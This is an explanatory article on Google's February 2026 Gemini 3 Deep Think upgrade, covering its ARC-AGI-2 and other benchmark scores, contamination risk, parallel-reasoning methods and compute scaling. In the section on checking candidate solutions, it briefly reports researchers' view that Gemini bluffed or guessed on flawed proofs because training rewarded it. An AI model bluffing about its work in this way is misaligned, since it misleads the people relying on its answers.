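# Google's February 2026 upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think and its 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2

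## What Google released on 12 February 2026

Deep Think is a mode of Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of language models. In this mode Gemini explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, which takes far more computation than it uses by default. On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgraded version for Gemini 3. In its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google reported 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples and applying it. It also reported 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and a rating of 3455 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Google also claimed gold-medal-level results on the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and described three early uses in research and engineering.

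The upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 45.1% three months earlier. A week after the upgrade, Google released the underlying model by itself, which made it clearer how much of the gain came from the Deep Think mode and how much from a better model.

### Reasoning models, modes and benchmarks

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being about three quarters of an English word. Before answering, a reasoning model generates working in which it can try an approach, check it and drop it. More working uses more computation but tends to give better answers on hard problems. Developers who build on Gemini can set the amount of working. Google Cloud's *Get started with Gemini 3* lists low, medium and high levels. The low level limits the model to fewer "thinking" tokens and suits simple tasks, while the high level, the default, leaves room for multi-step planning.

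Deep Think is a mode, which is a way of running a model. In December 2025, subscribers turned it on by choosing Gemini 3 Pro from the list of models and then selecting "Deep Think" in the prompt bar. A score for the mode therefore reflects both the quality of the underlying model and whatever the extra computation adds.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a set scoring method. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are in practice. For example, benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests. The first reason applies to Google's announcement. Google presented the upgrade as a tool for research problems with messy data and no single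 correct solution, but all the scores it published come from tests with settled answers or an agreed way of marking them.

Two technical terms come up with almost every one of those scores. The first is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves when it gets one attempt at each. Pass@8, the share it solves at least once in eight attempts, can be much higher. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. A model with a 10% chance on every problem would therefore be expected to score 10% on pass@1 and about 57% on pass@8.

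According to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which describes how the company obtained its February results, Gemini scores are pass@1 (one attempt per question) unless it states otherwise. For the smaller tests, Google averaged the scores from several runs of the whole set, which reduces random variation without giving the model extra chances. Models can still put different amounts of effort into a single attempt. Deep Think follows several lines of reasoning in parallel within one attempt, and only its final answer is scored.

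The other term is contamination, which means that a model's training data included test questions or very similar ones. The model may then reproduce an answer without being able to work it out, so its score overstates how well it can solve new problems. Test makers try to prevent this by keeping questions unpublished. That helps less with commercial models, because testers have to send the questions to the company's servers to get answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the ARC-AGI-2 competition, notes that this creates some risk of contamination for the 120 unpublished tasks that commercial systems have already received.

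Several of Google's other tests had less protection than that. The 2025 olympiad problems were public by February 2026, as were the Codeforces problems, which came from contests held between April and October 2025. When Google let the model search the web during Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked certain websites to keep the model from looking up the answers, but its evaluation document describes no comparable check of the training data. Contamination may not have happened, but outsiders can't rule it out from the published material.

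### From Gemini 2.5 to the February upgrade

Google previewed Deep Think at its I/O developer conference in May 2025. That summer, a version that took hours over a problem reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. On 1 August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its premium plan (Willison, 2025, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*). Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes this release as a faster variation of the gold-medal model that reached bronze level on the same olympiad in the company's internal tests. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

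Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the standard Gemini 3 model, on 18 November 2025. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced the release and gave the first scores for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was not yet available. On Humanity's Last Exam, Deep Think scored 41.0% without tools, against 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 45.1% with code execution, which let it write and run programs while it worked on a puzzle. Google held Deep Think back for further safety testing, then released it to Ultra subscribers on 4 December, ten weeks before the February upgrade (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*).

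Google replaced that version with the upgrade on 12 February 2026, the same day 9to5Google published *Gemini 3 Deep Think gets 'major upgrade' aimed at practical applications* (2026). Ultra subscribers got the upgrade immediately. For the first time, Google also offered selected researchers, engineers and companies access through its API, which lets other software send questions to the model.

One week later, on 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new standard model for general use. In the release post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google called the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results, so the February upgrade had been running on a model that Google had not yet announced.

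"Gemini 3 Deep Think" can mean either of two systems with very different scores. Google used the name for the weaker version of November and December, then used it again when it announced the February upgrade, and its evaluation document still does. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, now lists the same February scores under the newer name, which refers only to the upgrade, and describes the mode as "built on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro". The safety evaluation in the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), also treats Deep Think as a mode of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

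The newsletter writer thezvi recalls in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that observers at first took the upgrade to be the old Gemini 3 Pro with better software around it. If so, anyone willing to pay for enough computation could have built something similar from a model already on sale. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, used similar reasoning to argue that the release probably made little difference to safety compared with Gemini 3 Pro. Once Google had disclosed the new base model, thezvi thought the size of the jump made more sense, and the argument based on better software alone became much weaker.

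Stronger models have followed. Current ones include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon, which has been on general release since 10 November 2026. Fable 5.2 and Astra top Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

### The results and who measured them

Google compared the upgrade with its own Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It used the highest reasoning setting for which it could find or produce results. The figures below are percentages, except those for Codeforces, which are Elo ratings, a measure of skill also used in chess.

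| Test | February upgrade | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 84.6 | 31.1 | 68.8 | 52.9 | ARC Prize, for all four |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 48.4 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 34.5 | Google for the upgrade; Scale AI for Gemini 3 Pro; rival companies for their own models |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with search and code | 53.4 | 45.8 | 53.1 | 45.5 | Google for the Gemini models; rival companies for their own |
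| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 81.5 | 81.0 | 73.9 | 79.5 | Google for the Gemini models; rival companies for their own |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 81.5 | 14.3 | — | 71.4 | Google, for all |
| Codeforces (programming), Elo | 3455 | 2512 | 2352 | — | Google, for all |
| International Physics Olympiad 2025, theory | 87.7 | 76.3 | 71.6 | 70.5 | Google, for all |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter physics), pass@8 | 50.5 | 39.5 | 17.1 | 41.0 | Google, for all |
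| International Chemistry Olympiad 2025, theory | 82.8 | 69.6 | — | 72.0 | Google, for all |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, measured all four models in the top row on tasks it has not published. Google measured the upgrade's scores in every other row. Outside experts helped with some of the marking, but Google ran the model and chose the settings.

For the last five rows, Google found no official figures for its competitors' models, so it ran them itself through their public APIs. The advantage is that one tester gave every model the same problems. But the comparison also depends on how well Google's set-up suited models it did not build, and a company has little reason to work hard at getting the best out of a rival's product. In the rows that quote the rivals' own figures, by contrast, each company will have shown its model at its best, under conditions that may differ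 from Google's.

All three blank cells are for tests Google ran itself. Google left out Claude Opus 4.6 on the mathematics and chemistry olympiads because the model returned empty responses, and GPT-5.2 on Codeforces because requests to OpenAI's servers kept timing out. Google DeepMind does not say how many responses were empty or why. The cause might be a failure of the model, or a limit in the connection or the test software. Leaving the cells blank is fairer than entering zeros, but it means the upgrade has only one competitor from another company on each of these three tests.

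The upgrade's lead varies widely between tests. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, the version in Google's announcement, it leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 8.4 points. When the models may search the web and run code, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points. On MMMU-Pro it beats Gemini 3 Pro by half a point, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* took this as a sign that the upgrade improves abstract reasoning but hardly changes image processing.

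The February upgrade runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the difference between its scores and those in the Gemini 3 Pro column reflects both a new model and Deep Think. The proper baseline for measuring Deep Think's effect is Gemini 3.1 Pro without the mode, and Google DeepMind has published those scores for four of the nine rows. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.1%. The new model therefore accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the February upgrade, and Deep Think for the other 7.5. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 44.4%, so 6.9 points of the 10.9-point gain come from the model and 4 from Deep Think. With tools, the model adds 5.6 points and Deep Think adds 2. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 80.5%, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, and Deep Think adds one point.

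These point differences slightly understate Deep Think's gains, because points get harder to win as a score nears 100%. On ARC-AGI-2, Deep Think scores 84.6% and the plain model scores 77.1%, so Deep Think fails 15.4% of the test instead of 22.9%, or about a third fewer errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, where there is far more room to improve, it makes about 7% fewer errors.

Google has published no scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think on the olympiads, Codeforces or the condensed matter problems, so nobody outside the company can separate the new model's contribution from the mode's on those tests. They include some of the most striking gains, such as the rise from 14.3% to 81.5% on the mathematics olympiad. thezvi guessed that the new model accounts for most of the overall improvement, but admitted that this is hard to tell because Google chose different tests for the two releases.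 The guess is consistent with the results on every test that has scores both with and without the mode, except MMMU-Pro. The mode could plausibly matter more on mathematics olympiad problems, which require long chains of argument where one wrong step spoils the rest.

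## How Deep Think spends more computation on a problem

A language model uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so the simplest way to use more on a question is to write more tokens. Researchers call the computation used to answer a question inference-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. A reasoning model usually uses it to write a single chain of reasoning, in which each step builds on everything written so far. This works well unless the model makes a mistake early on, because the later steps then build on that mistake.

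Deep Think runs several chains of reasoning in parallel. TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) gives the example of a mathematical proof, which the mode might attempt by contradiction while also trying approaches based on Rolle's theorem and Newton's inequalities. Deep Think then compares the results, revises them or combines parts of them, and writes one final answer.

Researchers outside Google have published versions of this process. *Parallel-R1* (2025) prompts a model to branch mid-reasoning, wherever a step might benefit from more than one approach. The model writes at least two paths that don't refer to each other, summarises what they found, and continues from the summary. In *OPE* (2026), several "thinkers" each work on the whole problem, and a model then reads all their attempts and writes the answer. Its prompt includes a warning that the most common answer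 may be wrong, and that the right one may come from very few thinkers or none.

### What Google has disclosed

Google has not said which of these designs Deep Think resembles more. In August 2025, it said Deep Think generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them over time. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that generation of models, says Deep Think also critiques its hypotheses before it answers. When the mode moved to Gemini 3 in December, Doshi credited its benchmark scores to parallel reasoning but did not explain how it differed from the earlier version.

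Google also trained the model to work this way. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to teach the model to use its longer reasoning. Without such training, the parallel chains might all follow the same obvious idea, and the extra computation would achieve little. TechTalks thought the training algorithm was probably the key to Deep Think's performance and regretted that Google had given no details of it.

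*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description, but it covers an advanced version of Deep Think that Google used internally. Google trained that version on additional data from multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers also added a long series of calls after the main reasoning to verify the output before human experts checked it again. Google hasn't said whether the mode it sells includes these verification calls, so results from the internal system are weak evidence of what a subscriber would get.

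Google has not disclosed how many chains Deep Think runs, whether they exchange partial results, how the mode chooses between candidates, or how large the model is. The model card describes Gemini 2.5 as a sparse mixture-of-experts model, so only part of the network processes each token, but this doesn't reveal the size of either the whole network or the active part.

Some users tried to estimate the number of chains from Google's usage limits. Google at first allowed paying subscribers five Deep Think prompts a day, and later ten. InfoQ (2025) reports that some Reddit commenters took these limits as a sign of high running costs, perhaps comparable to running many copies of Gemini Pro at once. They may be right, but a few very long chains would also be expensive, and a shortage of chips could also explain the limits.

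### Why several attempts help, and what they depend on

The formula behind pass@8 works for any number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 16, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.8¹⁶, or about 2.8%. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem in one attempt therefore has about a 97.2% chance of producing at least one correct solution in sixteen.

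Deep Think has to return one answer, though, so it also has to find a correct one among the 16 attempts. On average, 3.2 of them are correct. If the system picks one at random, it is right 20% of the time, which is no better than making a single attempt and takes sixteen times the computation.

A majority vote does better if the correct answer is the most common one. Wrong answers are often scattered, because there are many ways to make a mistake, so a correct answer that turns up three or four times may win. But some problems have a tempting wrong answer. If each attempt has a 40% chance of giving that answer, and the other wrong answers all differ from one another, a vote among sixteen attempts finds the correct answer only about 15% of the time. That is worse than a single attempt, and adding more attempts lowers the success rate further.

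The other option is to check each candidate. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and one in ten wrong ones, and the system picks at random from the accepted solutions. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of being correct and accepted, and an 8% chance of being wrong and accepted, so the final answer is right about 71% of the time (0.20 divided by 0.28). Beyond a fairly small number of chains, only a better checker would raise this figure. Running a thousand chains instead of sixteen would not help, because the same proportion of accepted solutions would be wrong.

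Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, found that Gemini could recognise flaws it had missed while writing a solution if they separated the finished solution from the reasoning behind it and prompted the model suitably. They suggest that Gemini may have missed the flaws at first because training rewarded it for guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning made a wrong conclusion look better supported than it was. They built a separate checking step into Aletheia, a mathematics research agent that runs on Deep Think, and Aletheia outperformed Deep Think alone even when Deep Think used more computation.

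Assuming the chains are independent is also optimistic, because they all come from the same model and share its blind spots. If the model has a 40% chance of solving each of half the problems on a test and no chance on the rest, its average score on one attempt is 20%, as before. With sixteen attempts and a perfect checker, it would score almost exactly 50%, not 97%, because more attempts don't help on the problems it cannot solve. Chains may also repeat each other's ideas. *OPE* calls this information saturation and uses outlines to guide the different paths.

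### Refinement loops

A system can also use the results of a check to improve its candidate solutions. ARC Prize (2025) called this a refinement loop in its review of that year's puzzle competition. The system produces many candidates, analyses them to find what is wrong, uses that feedback to write better ones, and repeats the process.

The ARC puzzles suit this method because a proposed rule can be tested on each puzzle's own examples, where it has to turn every "before" grid into its "after" grid. Two of the competition's prize-winning entries worked this way. Jeremy Berman's system improved rules written in English, while Eric Pang's improved Python programs and built up a library of useful pieces.

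Something similar can happen within a chain of reasoning when the model detects a problem and tries again. ARC Prize gives an example of how much computation this can take. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think both solved puzzle 4cd1b7b2, but Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (about 70 words) and Deep Think used 138,000 (about 100,000 words).

ARC Prize took the comparison as evidence that higher reasoning settings use many more tokens even on problems that don't need them. The comparison covers only one puzzle, which *ARC Prize 2025* identifies as part of ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, and it used the version of Deep Think from before the February upgrade. Still, using more than 1,400 times as many tokens on a puzzle the ordinary model could already solve suggests that Deep Think was poor at stopping once it had done enough reasoning.

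Outsiders can build refinement loops around a model without changing it, as the company Poetiq did with Gemini 3 Pro. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq's software has the model propose solutions, evaluates feedback on them, refines the answers and runs a self-audit before settling on a final one. ARC Prize tested the system and found it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost per puzzle. Poetiq reported similar accuracy from the same software with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly twice the cost.

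Poetiq's system scored 54%, ahead of the 45.1% that Google had reported for Deep Think a few weeks earlier. This may help explain why observers at first thought the February upgrade was the old model with better software. But ARC Prize noted that the refinement systems it had seen were all specific to one kind of task, whereas Deep Think has to handle whatever a user types in. ARC Prize also listed two conditions for refinement to succeed. The underlying model must already know enough about the subject, and the task must provide a feedback signal that the system can verify, which ARC puzzles do but most scientific questions do not.

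### An open imitation of Deep Think

PRISM, an open method from March 2026, deals with questions that supply no such signal. To find out which parts of a Deep Think-style system produce the gains, its developers ran PRISM and several competing methods on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download.

PRISM starts with ten independent solutions to a problem. A checker, which is the same model with a different prompt, reviews each solution step by step and scores it between 0 and 1. When a few solutions hold most of the total score, PRISM copies the strong ones and drops weak ones, but it limits copies of any one solution to 30% of the pool.

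PRISM then rewrites every solution using the checker's comments, with a one-in-ten chance of trying a different approach instead of a local repair. It always keeps a rewrite that scores at least as well as the original. If the score falls from *s* to *s′*, it keeps the rewrite with probability (*s′*/*s*)^1.25. PRISM therefore keeps a rewrite with half the original's score about 42% of the time, which lets the search abandon an approach that looks good but doesn't work. After five rounds, PRISM adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

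The developers tested the methods on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and on 120 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs. The last column, calculated from the developers' cost estimates, shows roughly how many tokens each method used compared with a single attempt by the small model. In the debate method, the model revises each candidate in light of the others. Recursive self-aggregation repeatedly merges groups of candidates into new ones.

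| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Relative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.9 | 44.4 | 59.7 | 1 |
| Majority vote among ten | 76.7 | 58.9 | 65.8 | 11 |
| Debate, then majority vote | 85.6 | 72.2 | 65.0 | 58 |
| Recursive self-aggregation, then majority vote | 87.8 | 77.8 | 68.6 | 50 |
| PRISM | 90.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 85 |
| One attempt by the larger gpt-oss-120b | 77.8 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 2.5 |

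Even a plain vote among ten attempts improved scores greatly. Rewriting the candidates improved them much further on the mathematics problems, but on the science questions the debate method used five times as many tokens as the vote and did slightly worse. When a model chose the final answer from the debate instead of a vote, the score fell to 58.1%, below that of a single attempt. The developers found that in many cases rewriting spoiled correct solutions about as often as it repaired wrong ones, and that methods that steer candidates towards the majority view tend to lose a correct solution that appears in only one or two of the candidates.

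PRISM's checker seems to help mainly by guiding the rewriting. When the developers used it only to choose among the original ten solutions, the results were within about a point of a majority vote on all three tests. Recursive self-aggregation beat PRISM on HMMT with fewer tokens. Differences of two or three points between these methods mean little, given how much the scores varied between runs.

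In the bottom row of the table, one attempt by a larger model came within two points of PRISM on the science questions while using about a thirty-fourth of the tokens, although each of its tokens takes more computation. The February upgrade's gain on ARC-AGI-2 likewise came mostly from the new model. PRISM does show that a parallel system's results depend heavily on how it treats its candidates. Google hasn't disclosed how Deep Think does this, and PRISM can't reveal how Google's system works.

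### How accuracy rises with computation

Google has published curves that show how Deep Think's accuracy changes as it gets more computation. Because Deep Think explores ideas in parallel, Feng and colleagues could adjust how much computation it used on each problem. They ran the model once per problem at each level, so that they couldn't pick out the best attempts, and they switched off its tools. Human experts graded the answers.

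In *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Luong and Mirrokni (2026) tested olympiad-level mathematics with the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 proof problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Accuracy rose substantially as they increased computation by several orders of magnitude, then levelled off. They report a best score of about 90% for the January 2026 version.

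The published graphs use a logarithmic scale for computation, so each step to the right multiplies the amount. A steady climb on such a graph therefore means that each gain takes more additional computation than the last. For instance, if a model started at one unit of computation and each doubling added five points, the first five-point gain would take one more unit and the fifth would take sixteen more.

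The largest improvement came from changing the model. The January 2026 version needed about a hundredth of the computation to match the July 2025 version, which had reached the gold-medal standard. Feng and colleagues attribute the reduction to a stronger model and a set of new techniques. They don't describe the techniques, so nobody outside Google can tell how much of the reduction came from better parallel reasoning. With a very large amount of computation, the January version also solved the one 2025 olympiad problem that the July version had failed. The problem had been public for six months, and Feng and colleagues don't claim that the model had never seen it.

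The general shape of these curves is probably reliable because it appears over a wide range of computation, but the exact height of the plateau is less certain. With 30 problems and one run each, one extra solution moves the score by more than three points. Both versions were advanced research systems, and Google hasn't said how closely the January one matches the February upgrade that subscribers received.

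### Where more computation stops helping

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on FutureMath Basic, an internal Google test of PhD-level mathematics exercises. They concluded that the same scaling law held, but the results were much lower and less regular. In Luong and Mirrokni's account of the graph, the January version started at 0%, reached 30% fairly early, fluctuated, and ended at about 38%. Aletheia, which has a separate checking step, scored about 46% with less computation.

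Mathematicians who assessed the model found that its mistakes and hallucinations (invented facts or references) made it less effective on the long arguments that research requires. Feng and colleagues decided that more computation alone would not be enough for research-level mathematics, so they worked on improving the system around the model.

Missing knowledge is an obvious reason for such a limit, since a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more thinking can also do harm. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper Gemini model, on short factual questions, with instructions to answer only when it was sure. With more room to think, the model attempted more questions and hallucinated more as a result. When asked for the amount of a particular bail bond,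 it ran out of room at 256 tokens and declined to answer. With a larger allowance, it concluded that it had confirmed a figure and confidently gave a wrong answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also stopped improving early on questions that require linking four separate facts. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), its accuracy rose from 26.3% with an allowance of 100 thinking tokens to 34.0% with 500, then stayed flat, at 33.8% with 10,000. Part of the reason is that the model used only about 1,700 of the 10,000 tokens, by its own count. But that was still four times as many as it used with the allowance of 500, and accuracy didn't improve. Splitting the work between several agents in sequence lowered accuracy to 28.5% at the highest allowance.

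Both experiments used a weaker model than the one behind the February upgrade, and neither used Deep Think. But the upgrade's scores fit the same pattern. Deep Think removed a much larger share of the errors on ARC-AGI-2, where a solver can check a proposed rule against the examples and needs little outside knowledge, than on Humanity's Last Exam, where many questions depend on specialist knowledge.

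## The ARC-AGI-2 test and how the 84.6% was measured

An ARC-AGI-2 task shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has to draw the grid that the rule would produce from a new input. François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced the format in 2019 to measure how well a system copes with problems it could not have prepared for. Solvers need no language or facts about the world. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, they need only ideas that children usually acquire before age four, such as basic arithmetic and the notion of an object.

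The grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. People see the colours on a screen, while a language model receives rows of digits from 0 to 9. A typical task has three example pairs and one or two test grids. For each test grid, the solver chooses the height and width of the output and fills in every cell. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, an answer earns credit only if it matches the correct grid exactly.

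The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, so the 84.6% is a pass@2 score. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the test, it explained that some tasks are ambiguous by design and take two guesses to settle, and that the second attempt also protects solvers from mistakes in the puzzles. Google DeepMind lists pass@1 as the default for its February results and doesn't mention this exception. Every other system on the leaderboard also gets two attempts, so the comparison is fair, but Deep Think's success rate on the first try may have been lower.

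The 84.6% score doesn't match a whole number of solved tasks. The test has 120 tasks, so solving 101 would give 84.2% and solving 102 would give 85.0%. Deep Think probably received partial credit, with each grid worth half a mark in tasks that have two test grids. It would then have earned 101.5 marks out of 120. The same scheme fits Claude Opus 4.6's 68.8% (82.5 marks) and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% (92.5 marks).

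### A published puzzle

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) uses the public task e3721c99 to illustrate symbols that have a meaning only within one puzzle. The grid contains coloured rectangles with holes, which serve as a key, and other shapes with holes. The solver has to work out what colour each of these other shapes should be.

In the example pairs, each shape changes colour according to its number of holes. The solver has to work out this rule, and might first consider a shape's size, position or outline. If the key has a blue rectangle with one hole and a red rectangle with two, for instance, every shape with one hole becomes blue and every shape with two becomes red. In the test grid, the solver reads the key, counts the holes in each shape and fills in the matching colour.

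The counting is easy once the solver realises that the rectangles are a key. When ARC Prize gave puzzles like this to the reasoning models of early 2025, the models looked for symmetry and mirror images and noticed which elements were connected, but they didn't treat the shapes as symbols.

Other tasks combine several rules. In puzzle 898e7135, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize some coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. In cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one after another. Each object's position depends on where the previous one ended up, so a mistake halfway through puts every later object in the wrong place.

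ARC-AGI-2 is much harder than its predecessor, ARC-AGI-1, because its tasks require combining rules. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model at its medium setting scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues considered scores below 5% too low to mean much.

### How people did on the tasks

ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on members of the public before choosing the final set. Chollet and colleagues report that 407 people took part between November 2024 and May 2025. They worked alone at computers in a conference room in 90-minute sessions, and earned $115 to $150 plus $5 for each task they solved. Their performance had no clear relationship with their occupations or their experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles.

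ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two people had each solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. It also removed tasks that entrants in a 2020 contest had solved, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. Reviewers then compared the remaining tasks and removed duplicates, meaning tasks that the same program could probably solve.

The often-quoted figure of "100% human" comes from this selection process. It means that each task ARC Prize kept was solved by at least two testers, not that any one tester solved them all. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize's summary of the study, puts the average number of testers per task at nine or ten. If nine people each have an independent 50% chance of solving a task, at least two of them will succeed about 98% of the time, so a panel can come close to 100% even though its members fail half the tasks they try.

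The other common figure, 60%, is the average score of an individual tester, which ARC Prize published at the launch in March 2025. Chollet and colleagues later reported that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted in the tasks ARC Prize selected. Testing continued until May, which may explain why this figure is higher. They also report 62% for all the candidate grids, including those ARC Prize rejected, and 75% when they averaged the results by task. The 66% is probably the best figure to compare with Deep Think's score, because ARC Prize's documentation gives the same average for the public evaluation tasks, which ARC Prize matched in difficulty to the ones Deep Think took.

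The online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives a lower estimate, 53% at most. For the tasks used for commercial models, it takes an average of about 4.8 solvers per task, read from a chart in the paper, and divides it by the nine or ten people who tried each one. The calculation is rough because the number of testers varied from task to task. It also conflicts with ARC Prize's statement that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between its sets of tasks.

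All these averages are biased. Chollet and colleagues counted viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping it after that counted as failing it. According to the post, people also had a reason to skip tasks, because they earned $5 per solution and had limited time. A patient person would probably score higher than the average.

The selection rule, by contrast, inflates recorded success rates. A task that only one person in nine can solve has about a 26% chance of being solved by at least two of nine testers. If it is, it enters the test with a recorded success rate at least twice its true one.

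The February upgrade scored much higher than the average tester by any of these figures, though it fell short of 100%. A very good puzzle solver might beat 84.6%, but the study can't show this because it has no score for any one person on all 120 tasks. Participants attempted about 33 test grids each on average.

The post's author also suspected that some tasks have several reasonable answers, which would limit anyone's score. After Deep Think's result, he or she predicted that no system would ever exceed 95%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8%, equivalent to 115 tasks, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Unless GPT-6.2 was lucky or had seen some of the answers, ambiguity can explain only a handful of failures.

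### The hidden tasks and the verified score

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training tasks, which anyone may use to develop a system, and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. The public set is free to download, so a model may have trained on it. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private set but sends it to companies' servers to test their models. The private set is for the competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. Kaggle entries run without internet access, so no AI company receives the tasks.

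The 84.6% is a score on the semi-private set. Google DeepMind took it from ARC Prize's website, where it is labeled "ARC Prize Verified", meaning that the foundation ran the test itself on tasks it has kept hidden.

Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize uses the result of a single run, not an average. A run on the semi-private set may cost no more than $10,000, and companies must agree not to keep the data they receive during the test. To detect leaks, ARC Prize compares results on the public and semi-private sets. A model that has memorised public tasks should do better on those than on semi-private ones, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too.

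ARC Prize's donors include AI companies. The foundation says donors get no special access to hidden tasks and have no influence over what it tests or publishes. Three outside academics review its methods but don't check every result.

This is much stronger evidence than a score Google measured itself, because Google didn't run the test or mark the answers. But it still depends on Google keeping its promise about the data. ARC Prize had already used the semi-private set to test Gemini 3 Pro and the first Gemini 3 Deep Think, so the tasks had passed through Google's servers before the February run. No evidence has emerged that Google kept them. Even with these tasks hidden, a model can still practise on the 1,000 training tasks, which ARC Prize allows.

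### Whether Deep Think could run code

Hassabis and colleagues and Doshi both stated that the first Gemini 3 Deep Think scored its 45.1% with code execution. A model that writes a proposed rule as a program can test the rule exactly on the example grids. If the rule is right, the program also produces the final grid without the errors a model might make when writing out hundreds of digits.

Google didn't say whether the February upgrade could do this. It said only that ARC Prize had verified the score. Google DeepMind's evaluation document mentions code in connection with Humanity's Last Exam but not ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's policy is to test models without tools, including code execution, and to declare any exception in the test's configuration file.

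The February run therefore probably had no code execution, but this isn't certain. The policy's current wording dates from after the run, and ARC Prize has verified a Deep Think score with code execution before (the 45.1% result).

Whether the upgrade ran with code affects two comparisons. If it ran without code, the rise from 45.1% to 84.6% understates the improvement, because the earlier version used code. If it ran with code and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't, some of the 7.5-point difference between those two comes from the tool rather than Deep Think's parallel reasoning.

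### How much of the score could be luck

A test of 120 tasks gives only an estimate of how a system would do on puzzles of this kind in general. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.846 and *n* = 120, the standard error is 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 78% to 91%. The calculation accounts for chance in both the selection of puzzles and the model's performance on its single run. Partial credit makes the true standard error slightly smaller.

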